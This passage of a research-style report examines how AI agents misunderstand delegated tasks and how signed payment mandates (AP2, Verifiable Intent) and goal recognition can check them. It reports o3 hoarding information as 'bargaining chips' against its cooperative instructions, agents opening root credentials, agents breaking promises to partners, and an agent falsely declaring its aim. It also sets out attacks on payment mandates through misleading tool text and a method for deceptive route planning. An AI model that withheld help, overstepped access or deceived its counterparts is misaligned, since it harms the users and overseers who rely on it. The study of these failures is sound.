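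The check also doesn't catch the two uses of "total price", because both agents can enter a number in dollars. In any typed field, only a shared definition removes such a difference.

She and her colleagues describe three errors that an agent can make when it turns a request into a tool call. It can pick the wrong tool, for instance by sending Daniel $30 when the user wanted to request $30 from him. It can pick the right tool but fill in a value that nobody gave it. Or it can choose one of several readings without checking, as when a user asks it to "handle" some payment requests and it pays them. All of these calls pass schema validation because they are well formed.

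Their program, ProvenanceGuard, instead checks whether the tool, the values and the reading can be traced to the user's request, the tool's documentation or earlier results. On one set of agent runs, its error rate on misaligned runs was 2.1%, compared with 44.3% for a language model that simply judged each action. On another set, the rates were 18.7% and 32.4%. A check like this could reveal that nobody said 30 chairs would do. It would probably be less effective for the fire rating, because an order for 40 ordinary chairs can be traced to a request for 40 chairs.

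### When to ask

Asking the principal is the obvious remedy, but it isn't free. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, count the interruption, the delay while the agent waits, and the trust that users lose in an agent that keeps asking. Ideally, they write, an agent asks when the expected value of the information exceeds these costs. In its simplest form, the rule is:

```
ask when  p × L > c,   that is, when  p > c / L
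```

- `p` is the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong.
- `L` is the cost of acting on a wrong guess.
- `c` is the cost of asking.

Suppose a wrong reading of "Friday" costs $500, because the firm has to hire chairs at short notice, and asking a question costs $20 of somebody's time. The agent should then ask if its chance of being wrong is above 20 / 500, or 4%. An agent that is 97% sure should go ahead, because guessing costs $15 on average, but one that is 90% sure should ask, because guessing would cost $50 on average.

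This assumes that the answer resolves the ambiguity. If only half of answers do, a question removes half of the expected loss, and the threshold doubles to 8%.

The cost of a mistake can also depend on which way the agent guesses. Suppose shipping early costs an extra $60, and the supplier's agent thinks there is a chance q that the buyer means arrival. Guessing "dispatch" has an expected cost of 500q, and guessing "arrival" costs 60(1 − q). Asking is cheaper than either guess when q is between 4% and about 67%. Above that, the agent should ship early, even though it may be wrong up to a third of the time.

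The rule also assumes that one party pays all the costs. If the firm would lose the $500 but the supplier would pay for the question, a purely self-interested supplier has no reason to ask unless the contract makes it bear some of the loss.

The hardest number to estimate is p. An agent can at least list the readings of an ambiguous phrase, but it has nothing to list when a fire rating is missing. It will therefore set p close to zero and, following the rule, carry on.

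### Along a chain of agents

Suppose the firm's request passes to its buying agent, then to a broker, a supplier's agent and a courier's agent. Each of the four receivers has a 4% chance of misreading "by Friday", and a single misreading is enough to cost the firm $500. No receiver gains by asking, because 4% is exactly the threshold. But if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15%, and the expected loss is about $75.

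Four separate questions would cost $80, so none of the agents made a mistake by its own calculation. The firm would do much better if its buying agent asked once, for $20, and wrote the answer into an intent that every later agent could read. This is an advantage of explicit intents, though it depends on each agent passing the text on unchanged.

Questions also work less well further down the chain. The courier's agent may have to send its question through three other agents to reach the firm. Any of them might save time by guessing, and the courier's agent would then receive a confident answer that is no better than its own guess would have been.

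Summaries add another problem because they tend to omit doubts and qualifications. In a hypothetical example from *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026), a head of state asks an AI assistant to write to the defence ministry, without saying whether the ministry should prepare for something or do it. The assistant assumes the more drastic meaning. The ministry's assistant takes the letter for an order, and the minister reads the lack of hedging in its summary as urgency. Abbaschian contrasts this with ordinary conversation, where people start to correct a misunderstanding about once every 1.4 minutes. The analysis covers exchanges between two parties and doesn't address how errors build up along a chain.

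### Experiments on users who instruct agents

Pu and colleagues measured how much agents' performance drops when information is missing and how much asking questions helps. They took tasks from three benchmarks covering office work, software repair and the use of online tools. A language model deleted one or two pieces of information from each task, and the researchers ran trials to see whether agents then failed, got mixed results or guessed correctly. The final set has 285 incomplete tasks. In one condition, agents could question a user simulated by a language model, which had the original text and helped only with the deleted parts.

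On the 100 tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every complete version in at least one of three attempts. It solved 47% of the incomplete versions without asking and 78% when it could ask. GPT-5.2 solved 100% of the complete versions, 42% of the incomplete versions without asking, and 74% when it could ask, which it did in 97% of its attempts. On software repair, GPT-5.2 improved from 69% to 91% by asking, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of its attempts and did not improve.

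The design partly explains the initial drop. The researchers kept only tool-use tasks that all three reference models could pass by meeting at least 75% of the checkpoints, and half of the incomplete versions they selected were ones that agents had consistently failed. The recovery is more informative, but it is close to a best case because the simulated user always had the answer.

Agents also asked fewer questions when asking seemed more burdensome to the user. In 300 attempts, Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when its prompt described a user sitting with it and waiting to help, and 124 when the prompt described a busy executive. The option to ask raised its score for partial progress by 25.6 percentage points in the first case and 16.7 in the second. The number of questions changed in the direction the rule predicts, although Pu and colleagues didn't test whether the model asked the right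 number.

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at what agents do when nobody replies. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks, one complete and six in which the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. They ran each version three times with every combination of five models and four harnesses (the software that feeds a model its context and runs its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs.

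| Version of the task | Finished | Finished within the rules | Agent asked | Estimate if the user had answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
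| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

For the last column, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked the user a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version. This assumes that the user's answer would have restored everything that was missing.

Agents often notice a missing goal because it stops the work, but a missing prohibition doesn't keep them from finishing. Agents that weren't given the rules finished as often as agents that were, but they broke a rule in every run they finished. They asked questions in only about one run in twenty, so answers would hardly have helped.

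The 0% result is less severe than it looks, because Huang and colleagues judged agents by deleted rules that the agents had no way to know, and gave them tools that open protected information. Still, a cautious agent might have hesitated in some of these cases. In one task, GLM-5.3 read a packet of root credentials, which normally give full control of a system, in all three attempts without the rules and in none of the three with them.

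Pu and colleagues also deleted constraints, and asking then helped a great deal, raising Opus 4.5's score on the affected tool-use tasks from 36.7% to 77.5%. The two studies use "constraint" differently, which is a small example of the fourth fault. Pu and colleagues include details such as a budget or a threshold, whose absence an agent can often see, while Huang and colleagues mean limits on what the agent may do or open. In the chair order, a missing price limit would be a gap of the first kind, while the missing fire rating is more like the second. Pu and colleagues also gave agents a special tool for asking, and having that tool is itself a hint to ask.

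The two studies agree that vague wording can keep an agent from noticing that information is missing. Pu and colleagues found that phrases such as "the file" often led agents to confidently assume the wrong thing, whereas leaving the detail out entirely might have prompted them to ask. In Huang and colleagues' runs, agents asked more than twice as often about a missing goal as about an ambiguous one.

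Asking users for clarification can also make an agent perform worse. In *DRIFT-BENCH*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put faults into users' instructions and saw agents' performance drop by about 40%. Clarifying questions helped agents that could inspect the system they were working on, such as a database, but hurt agents that worked through online services they couldn't inspect. Bao and colleagues attribute the harm to an overloaded context.

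### How far these results apply between agents

A model that overlooks gaps in a person's message, such as a missing prohibition, will probably overlook them in an agent's message too, since it has no obvious way to spot them there.

The benefits of asking are less certain. The simulated user in Pu and colleagues' study had the answer and no reason to withhold it. A buying agent may lack information about whether the chairs need a fire rating, and it may withhold how late they can arrive because that would help the supplier bargain. A supplier's agent on A2A is also opaque, like the services that caused problems in Bao and colleagues' tests.

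A question also costs less if the other agent already knows the answer. Asking might then cost a cent, which lowers the threshold for the $500 mistake to 0.002%. Agents could afford to check almost everything with each other, as long as the extra messages don't confuse them. If the answer has to come from a person at the firm, the question costs $20 again.

### Experiments on agents that work together

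There is less direct evidence on agents. Three recent studies cover agents that debate, write code side by side or share information, but none covers an agent handing a task to another.

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,211 multi-round debates in which a group of agents got a problem wrong. They labelled each debate with every fault they found. In 98 debates (about 3%), the agents interpreted the task or its terms differently. In 1,993 (62%), agents kept to a wrong framing even after a correction or a competing view came up. Mismatched interpretations were also among the easier errors to correct.

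A marketplace would probably produce more mismatches than these debates did. Agents in a debate start from the same problem, want the same thing and see each other's answers, so differences are less likely to arise and are soon noticed. Even so, the counts suggest that agreement is a poor sign of understanding, and a buyer and a supplier could agree completely on an order for the wrong chairs.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks based on real software projects. Each agent had to add one feature to its own copy of the same program. It saw only its own assignment but could message its partner at any time. The researchers then merged the two copies and tested both features. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks, roughly half as often as a single agent assigned both features. Removing the message channel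 made no significant difference, and GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 27.9% of tasks either way.

The messages did help agents avoid conflicting edits. Among pairs where an agent sent a plan in the first turn, 29.4% made conflicting edits, compared with 51.5% of other pairs. But edits can still fail to work together even when their text doesn't conflict.

In one failed task, both agents were extending a function that sorts items into groups. One was adding an option to treat capital and small letters as different, which should have been off by default. The other was adding an option to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. The first agent mentioned the correct default, but the second later reported that the option was on by default, and neither noticed the contradiction.

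Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand. They attributed 42% to agents that acted as if their partner's clearly announced work didn't exist, 32% to agents that didn't do what they had promised, and 26% to poor communication, such as unanswered questions. Clearer messages would mainly help with the last group.

Because of the study's design, these results are weaker evidence against explicit intents than they first appear. The prompt instructed agents to exchange exact line numbers and avoid merge conflicts but included little about agreeing on how the features should behave, which may be partly why the agents neglected meaning. The researchers also didn't test what happens when each agent receives a full statement of what its partner's feature must do. The models date from 2025, so today's much stronger ones may do better.

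*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an experiment that removed nearly every obstacle to cooperation. Ten copies of a model each held different pieces of information and needed four pieces to complete a task. A public directory listed who had what, and sending a piece cost nothing. The instructions told every agent to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. A second version added an explicit protocol that told agents to request what they needed, send what others requested, and submit each task as soon as they could.

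| Model | Share of the maximum without the protocol | Change in completed tasks with it | Resulting share, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | +99.3% | 77% |
| o3 | 16.9% | +82.6% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | +78.0% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | +64.4% | 10% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | +25.3% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | +20.6% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | +5.9% | 69% |
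| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | +2.4% | 81% |

The two models that gained least had less room to improve because they started highest, although Sonnet 4 still left almost a third of the possible work undone. OpenAI's o3 had a different problem, as it evidently knew how to do the task but was holding information back. It reached 94.9% of the maximum when the researchers' software automatically sent it everything it requested, but 15.2% when the software made the requests and o3 only had to respond. In its private notes, o3 wrote about leverage and bargaining chips, and a small bonus for each piece of information it shared nearly tripled its output.

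Both versions of the instructions stated the desired outcome explicitly, but adding a list of steps helped most of the models. A clearly stated goal therefore wasn't enough, even among agents given the same one. "Cooperate" may itself have been underspecified, since the original instructions never said that an agent should answer every request.

### Do explicit intents reduce misunderstanding?

Stating a limit works well when the receiving agent has no reason to ignore it. In Huang and colleagues' study, agents kept to the rules in 98.7% of runs with complete instructions and in 4.7% of runs with the constraints missing. This is a strong reason to write down the fire rating, but it isn't evidence that the rating should go in a special field, because none of these experiments compared ordinary sentences with a structured intent containing the same information.

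A neat structure might even make agents less likely to ask about missing information. Agents asked the fewest questions when nothing in the request seemed to be missing, and an intent with every field filled in looks complete. If the buyer's form has no field for fire safety, a supplier's agent may be less likely to ask about it than if the buyer had sent a rambling email about a training day. Nobody seems to have tested this, though it would be easy to do.

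An explicit intent also helps little if the partner ignores what it reads, as many of the coding agents did, or bargains instead, as o3 did. Different models may also interpret the same announcement differently.

The claim therefore seems right for limits that the principal knows about and remembers to state, and unproven for the rest. Khatua and colleagues' study suggests a simple addition. In a few successful runs, one agent made a specific proposal and the other explicitly confirmed it. A supplier's agent could make such a proposal by describing what it is about to deliver: 40 chairs, no fire rating, at the firm's door by 5 p.m. on Friday, with delivery charged separately. That message would expose three of the four faults if someone on the buyer's side knows about the insurer's rule. The firm would still have to decide whether 30 chairs on Friday are better than 40 on Monday.

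## What a signed intent proves

Suppose the firm has settled on 40 chairs by Friday for at most $6,000, and its agent declares this intent to a supplier. The supplier still has to decide whether the intent really came from the firm and whether the firm authorized this agent to spend the money.

A digital signature is data that a sender computes from a message and a secret number called a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed.

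People often say that a signature proves an intent, but that could mean any of five things.

| Claim | In the chair order | What can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The firm declared this intent | A signature, if the supplier knows that the key belongs to the firm |
| Integrity | Nobody has altered it since | A signature |
| Authorisation | The firm allowed this agent to act on it | The firm's signature on a message that names the agent's key |
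| Compliance | The purchase stays within the limits | A program that compares the purchase with the limits, if it can evaluate them |
| Faithfulness | The limits express what the firm wanted | Nothing cryptographic |

The mathematics alone proves only the intent's integrity. Proving its source also requires a trustworthy record of who owns each key, and the firm must keep its private key secret. Checking compliance is an ordinary comparison of documents, though signatures ensure that everyone compares the same ones.

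### A purchase while the user is away

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as a way for agents to pay on behalf of users. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues note in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) that the current version, 0.2, dates from April 2026 and added support for purchases that an agent completes while the user is absent.

AP2 authorises agents through signed mandates. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. Each can be open, meaning it sets limits, or closed, meaning it approves a specific purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five roles: the shopping agent, the merchant, the merchant's payment processor, the credential provider that supplies the means of payment, and the trusted surface. The trusted surface is the screen where the user gives consent, and no language model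 may run it.

If the firm's office manager places the chair order and then goes home, the purchase follows the steps in AP2's *Flow Examples*:

1. The manager asks for the chairs. The shopping agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate.
2. The trusted surface displays both drafts, confirms the manager's identity, for instance with a fingerprint, and signs them. The open mandates include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. The manager leaves.
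3. The agent fills a cart at the supplier's shop. The supplier signs a checkout, which lists the items and the total.
4. The agent writes a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate for this cart and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash of the supplier's checkout, a short fingerprint that changes if the checkout does. Each also contains a hash that ties it to its open mandate.
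5. The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, which checks one against the other and issues a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and both Checkout Mandates to the supplier. The supplier checks that the closed mandate matches its cart and that the cart meets the limits in the open one, then starts the payment.
7. The payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this checkout. The supplier and the processor each return a signed receipt.

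If the supplier or the credential provider can't determine whether a limit is met, it can return an "unresolved constraint" error. The manager then has to come back and approve the closed mandates in person. All of these checks have to run in deterministic code, even if a language model handles the rest of the supplier's side.

Together, the main checks amount to this condition:

```
accept  ⇔   V(k_user, O)   ∧  k_agent ∈ O
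         ∧  V(k_agent, P)  ∧  h(O) ∈ P  ∧  h(C) ∈ P
         ∧  C ∈ A(O)
```

- `O` stands for the open mandates, `P` for the closed mandates and `C` for the supplier's signed checkout.
- `V(k, m)` means that the signature on m is valid under key k, and `h` is the hash.
- `A(O)` is the set of purchases that the limits in O allow.

The first line of the condition covers source and authorisation, the second ties the agent's choice to one cart and one set of limits, and the third covers compliance. Let W be the set of purchases the firm would actually accept. The limits are safe for the firm only if everything in A(O) is also in W, but W isn't part of the condition and no verifier has access to it. Verifiers can pass a purchase the firm doesn't want if the limits are too wide, and will reject purchases it would have liked if they are too narrow.

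The first line also needs qualifying, because the key that signs for the user may not be the user's. AP2 lets the company that provides the agent sign instead, and verifiers then rely on a list of providers they trust. The sample mandate in AP2's *Checkout Mandate* has a signing key labelled "agent-provider-key-1". A supplier that receives such a mandate has a software company's assurance of the manager's approval, which is weaker evidence than the manager's own signature.

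### Which limits the mandates can hold

AP2 defines two kinds of limit for the checkout, a list of allowed merchants and a list of line items. Each line item has a quantity and a set of acceptable product codes. In one example, the user will accept red or blue shoes plus one particular pair of socks. A cart with both pairs of shoes fails, and so does one without the socks. The quantities have to match exactly, and the agent can't split an order across two checkouts. The firm's flexible intent, 30 to 40 chairs at no more than $150 each, therefore doesn't fit in a single line item.

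None of AP2's standard limits covers delivery, so a user can't use them to require delivery "by Friday". The *Payment Mandate* can limit the date of payment, and mandates can expire. Developers may define a new type of limit if they specify its name, format and method of evaluation, but a supplier would then have to support it.

Even a price limit can be misread. AP2 defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, so $6,000 should be written as 600000, but an example beside the definition gives a maximum of 100.50. A developer who followed the example would write 6000.00, which a program that counts in cents might read as $60. Both sides could verify every signature and still disagree about the budget by a factor of 100.

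Separating the two mandates helps the buyer bargain, because the supplier can check what the agent may buy without learning how much it may spend. The $6,000 limit belongs in the Payment Mandate, which goes to the credential provider, while the supplier receives the Checkout Mandate. This protection would be weaker if the supplier processed its own payments, since the processor may also receive the payment mandates.

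### Using a mandate twice

A valid mandate can do harm if someone uses it more than once. Agents often retry a request when they get no answer, and several copies of an agent may work at once. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, by Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026), used simulations to study this problem in the first version of AP2. A verifier that checked only signatures and expiry dates stopped none of the repeated or misdirected mandates. A verifier that also accepted each mandate only once, and only for its intended task and merchant, stopped all of them and took about 3.8 milliseconds per check.

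Version 0.2 adds defences against reuse. It ties each closed mandate to one checkout and forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. An agent that obeys this rule won't order 80 chairs from two suppliers. But AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so someone else has to check that it obeys. A supplier can't see an order placed elsewhere, but the credential provider is better placed to check because both purchases would need a payment token from it.

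### Verifiable Intent

In March 2026, Mastercard published Verifiable Intent, a draft specification it developed with Google. The specification's overview, *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), describes a chain of up to three signed layers.

| Layer | Who signs | What it contains | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The credential provider | The user's identity, part of the card number and the public key of the user's device | About a year |
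| 2, immediate mode | The user's device | The final cart and payment | About 15 minutes |
| 2, autonomous mode | The user's device | Limits on both, and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3, autonomous mode only | The agent | The final payment, for the card network, and the final cart, for the merchant | About 5 minutes |

In immediate mode, the user approves exact values, such as three tennis balls for $5.99, and the agent only forwards them. It can't decide anything because layer 2 doesn't name an agent's key. In autonomous mode, the user might ask for a racket and some balls for under $300 from a particular shop. The agent then picks the products and signs layer 3 in two parts. These share a hash so that nobody can combine one cart's payment with another's contents.

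The long lifetime of the autonomous layer suits an agent that waits for a price to drop, but the permission is also more likely to remain valid after the user no longer wants the purchase. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task.

Both systems use selective disclosure, which lets the holder of a signed document reveal some fields and hide others. The signer combines each field with a random value, hashes the result, and signs the list of hashes instead of the fields. To reveal the list of chairs, the agent sends the supplier that field and its random value. The supplier recomputes the hash and finds it in the signed list. It learns nothing about the other fields, and the random values prevent it from discovering the budget by hashing likely amounts until one matches. The card network can check the payment the same way without seeing what the firm bought.

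Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, describes AP2 as the layer that defines and communicates consent and Verifiable Intent as the layer that proves it. The two overlap more than this suggests, since both consist of checkout and payment mandates in the same signed format. Google and Mastercard have given them to the alliance to standardise. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for card payments, is working on a related framework. Before, during and after a transaction, EMVCo's proposed "Intent Services" would let the parties to the payment register and look up what the consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

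The marketing goes further than the specification. In Mastercard's announcement, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Fourez (2026) asks how anyone can know that an agent is doing exactly what its user asked. The specification offers evidence that the agent stayed "within the scope delegated by a human user". Under the specification, a program can enforce limits such as the amount and the merchant, but descriptive fields such as brand, colour and size only provide context. Someone who asks for a medium jacket could therefore receive a small one without any check failing, even if the signed record includes the size.

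### The August 2026 security analysis

Aviv and colleagues examined version 0.2 of AP2 as a whole, including the messages and tools around it. They assumed that the cryptography works, that developers implement it as specified, and that no language model runs the trusted surface. They then set out eight security requirements:

| Requirement | Claim it mainly supports |
|---|---|
| The trusted surface shows the mandate accurately and records the user's approval | Source |
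| Verifiers can trace each mandate to a key that is allowed to sign it | Source, authorisation |
| Each verifier makes its own checks instead of relying on another party's word | Compliance |
| Both closed mandates refer to the same checkout and, if the user is absent, to their open mandates | Integrity |
| Verifiers enforce the limits when the user is absent | Compliance |
| Keys stay secret, and records of identities and addresses stay genuine | Source |
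| Verifiers reject expired or reused closed mandates | Authorisation |
| Mandates, checkouts and receipts remain available for disputes | All of the above, at a later date |

The right-hand column does not include faithfulness. The requirement to enforce limits explicitly "does not assume that the encoded constraints faithfully represent the user's intent". A verifier can confirm only that a purchase matches the limits, but AP2's own specification is less precise and says that the limits let a verifier confirm that the purchase matches the user's intent.

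Aviv and colleagues listed 48 threats in five families.

| What goes wrong | Threats |
|---|---|
| The mandate comes to mean something the user didn't intend | 10 |
| Verifiers attribute a mandate or receipt to the wrong party | 9 |
| A participant trusts the wrong software, registry or connection | 13 |
| The purchase no longer matches the conditions or the moment the user approved | 9 |
| The records don't show who was responsible | 7 |

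They rated eight of the threats as high risk in at least one of five ways of setting up AP2, and showed on their own test system that all eight were possible. One researcher assigned the ratings, but eight outside experts chose the same severity band in 111 of 120 cases, so the ratings don't seem peculiar to that researcher.

The main finding is that an attacker often doesn't need to forge anything. An agent drafts a mandate from product descriptions, tool results and other agents' messages, none of which the signatures cover. If this material is misleading, the agent can draft the wrong limits and the user can approve them, and every later check will still pass. The recommended defences therefore apply before anyone signs. For example, the agent may take a price from a seller's text but must never use that text as a reason to raise the user's limit. The trusted surface should also show the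 exact maximum and indicate when the mandate doesn't restrict who receives the money.

The researchers also built a scanner to find such weaknesses in AP2 software and tried it on 18 planted cases, none of which concerned missing records of who was responsible. The scanner consistently found all nine cases from three of the other families, but only five of the nine in which the mandate's meaning could drift from the user's intent. The sample is very small, and the researchers ran the scanner only on their own system. Still, the results are consistent with faithfulness being harder to check than the rest, since a program can look for a missing signature check but has no record of what the user wanted.

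The researchers had no complete public version of AP2 to test, so their results show what can go wrong but not how often. Some of the weaknesses also depend on how a company connects its agents and tools, which AP2 does not specify.

### Forty chairs of the wrong size

A valid mandate can fail without an attacker. Suppose the manager asks for "40 chairs, at most $6,000". The agent finds a "stacking chair, beech" with the code CH-220 for $120. The chair is made for primary schools, with a seat 30 centimetres off the floor, but the agent overlooks this. It puts CH-220 in the open Checkout Mandate. The trusted surface shows 40 beech stacking chairs and a limit of $6,000, and the manager approves.

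| Check | Signed limit | Purchase | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | The manager's approval, naming the agent's key | The agent's signature with that key | Pass |
| Merchant and payee | This supplier | This supplier | Pass |
| Product | CH-220 | CH-220 | Pass |
| Quantity | 40 | 40 | Pass |
| Total | At most $6,000 | $4,800 | Pass |
| Expiry | Friday | Tuesday | Pass |

On Thursday, 40 children's chairs arrive. The first four claims all hold. The firm declared the intent, nobody altered it, the agent had permission, and the purchase met every limit, but those limits didn't express what the firm wanted.

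AP2 has two safeguards against such mistakes. Its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires an agent to repeat back what it thinks the user wants before the user leaves. The agent does this here, but "40 beech stacking chairs" sounds right to the manager. A merchant may also call the user back if it is unsure that it can meet the request, for instance because the request doesn't name a specific product. Here the agent has turned the manager's vague wish into an exact product code, so the supplier has no reason to ask.

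The firm could add a new type of limit for seat height, say at least 43 centimetres. That would catch this mistake, but only if someone thought of it in advance. The supplier would also have to state the height in its signed checkout. The signature would show only that the supplier stated that height, not that the chairs are that high. The firm could still use a false figure as evidence against the supplier later.

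The signed record still has some value after the mistake. It rules out theft, tampering and overspending, so the parties can argue about the choice of product. It will probably help the supplier more than the firm, because it shows that the manager approved CH-220. It doesn't show whether the agent misread the catalogue, the catalogue was misleading or the manager was careless. It also doesn't settle who pays, because AP2 and Verifiable Intent both leave dispute resolution to others.

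### Messages that carry proof

Some disputes are about what happened rather than what anyone wanted. A proof-carrying message includes evidence that certain recorded events took place, and the receiver can check that evidence without trusting the sender. If the supplier's agent reports that the chairs have arrived, it might attach the courier's signed record of 40 items delivered at 4:10 p.m. on Thursday. The firm's agent can then check the courier's signature.

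AP2's receipts work similarly. Each one is signed, contains the hash of a closed mandate, and states whether the checkout or payment succeeded. An agent that claims to have paid can show the receipt. To settle a dispute, an investigator recomputes the hashes and checks that the mandates, checkout and receipts belong together.

Such a proof covers only events that someone recorded. The gaps Aviv and colleagues list include verifiers that leave no evidence of their checks, and privacy rules that require companies to delete records needed to settle a dispute. A signed record can also be wrong. The courier can truthfully record 40 items without opening a box, and its signature would look the same if it had left them at the wrong building.

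More advanced cryptography can prove that a particular program produced a particular result without revealing all of its inputs. A buying agent could use this to prove that a $4,800 offer is within its signed limit while keeping the limit secret. The proof would be stronger evidence of compliance, but the program would still compare the offer with the limit as written, so it would approve the children's chairs.

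### Passing a mandate along

The firm's agent may hand the order to a broker, which hands it to another agent. AP2 does not currently cover this kind of delegation, and the chain in Verifiable Intent runs from the credential provider to the user to a single agent. If the broker rewrites the order in its own words and signs it, the supplier can verify the broker's signature but not what the firm approved.

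One solution is to send the firm's original mandate along with every later one and require that each agent only narrow the limits:

```
A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ … ⊇ Aₙ
```

Here A₀ is the set of purchases the firm allowed, and each later set contains the purchases one agent allowed the next to make. If the firm's limit is $6,000, its agent may give the broker a limit of $5,700, and the broker may pass on a limit of $5,500 but not $5,900. The supplier can check each signature and each step if the agents use types of limit that it can compare.

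A signed intent would stop an intermediary from raising the budget or dropping the firm's fire-rating requirement. It wouldn't ensure that the intermediary chose well, because a broker could narrow the order to the one supplier that pays it a commission. It also can't correct an error in A₀. If the firm's mandate mistakenly names CH-220, every later agent can stay within it and the firm will still get children's chairs.

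The seller's side can have hidden steps too. Aviv and colleagues describe marketplaces that deal with the buyer under one name while other businesses supply the goods. The marketplace's signature proves that it accepted the order, but the mandates may not identify the business that packed the chairs.

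## Comparing a declared intent with the agent's actual aim

A signature can show which agent declared an intent, but not whether the declaration is sincere. Suppose an agent tells a supplier that it wants 40 chairs by Friday, when it is really collecting prices for a competitor. The supplier might find evidence of the deception in the agent's actions, in the reasoning its language model writes before the agent acts, or in the model's internal computations.

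### Inferring an aim from behaviour

Goal recognition is the task of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from some of its actions. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, describe it as planning in reverse. The observer starts with a list of possible goals, gives each a prior probability, and updates these with Bayes' rule:

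```
P(G | O)  =  P(O | G) × P(G) / P(O)
```

G is a possible goal and O is what the observer has seen the agent do. P(O) is the same for every goal, so the observer can calculate the numerator of Bayes' rule, P(O | G)P(G), for each goal and scale the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the supplier has read the declaration and thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the agent wants to buy and a 0.1 chance that it is only collecting prices. The agent then sends three requests for the prices of other chairs, without asking about stock or delivery. A buyer would send such a request with probability 0.2, and a price collector with probability 0.8.

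| Requests so far | Odds of buying to collecting | Probability of buying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 9 to 4 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 9 to 16 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 9 to 64 | 0.12 |

After three requests, the calculation gives 0.9 × 0.2³ = 0.0072 for buying and 0.1 × 0.8³ = 0.0512 for collecting, so the probability that the agent is buying is about 0.12. This assumes that the requests are independent. If the agent's software always sends them in threes, the supplier learns nothing new from the second and third, and the probability stays at 0.69.

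The supplier still needs a source for the figures 0.2 and 0.8. Ramírez and Geffner derive such likelihoods from costs. For each goal, a planning program finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions and the cheapest plan that doesn't:

```
P(O | G) / P(not O | G)  =  exp(−β × Δ)
Δ  =  cost(G with O) − cost(G without O)
```

The constant β sets how strongly the agent prefers lower-cost plans. If β is 1, a likelihood of 0.2 means that the plan cost of buying is about 1.4 units higher if the agent sends the request than if it doesn't.

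Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on puzzles such as arranging lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. When the observer saw 10% of the actions, the true word was always among those ranked most likely, but on average six words tied for first. When it saw every action, ties were rare.

The observer doesn't always rank the true goal as most likely, even when the agent pursues it efficiently. A buyer can ask for prices or order straight from the catalogue, while a price collector has to ask. A request for prices is therefore evidence of collecting, even if an honest buyer sent it. The observer can also miss the true goal by leaving it off the list of candidates. For example, the agent might be trying to find out whether the supplier is short of stock.

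A supplier could use a language model to infer an agent's actual aim. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) compares four models with an older method that looks for landmarks, the actions that every plan for a goal must include. The table shows how often the true goal was among those ranked most likely, across four kinds of planning problem.

| Recogniser | Seeing 10% of the actions | Seeing all of them |
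|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 45% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 25% |

GPT-4o relied on what usually happens in such problems and barely used the extra evidence. GPT-OSS led early partly because it named about five goals at once. Newer models may well do better, but the most informative landmark of a purchase, the order itself, would still come last.

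All of these tests used agents that weren't trying to hide anything. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) uses the method of Ramírez and Geffner to help an agent mislead its observer. In its example, a convoy is taking an important person to one of five places while an enemy tries to guess which. The convoy can calculate how likely each destination would look to the enemy from every point on the map. It can then take a route that makes a false destination look likelier than the real one, or that keeps several looking equally likely. A deceptive route need not be longer, since one route may be the shortest way to several places.

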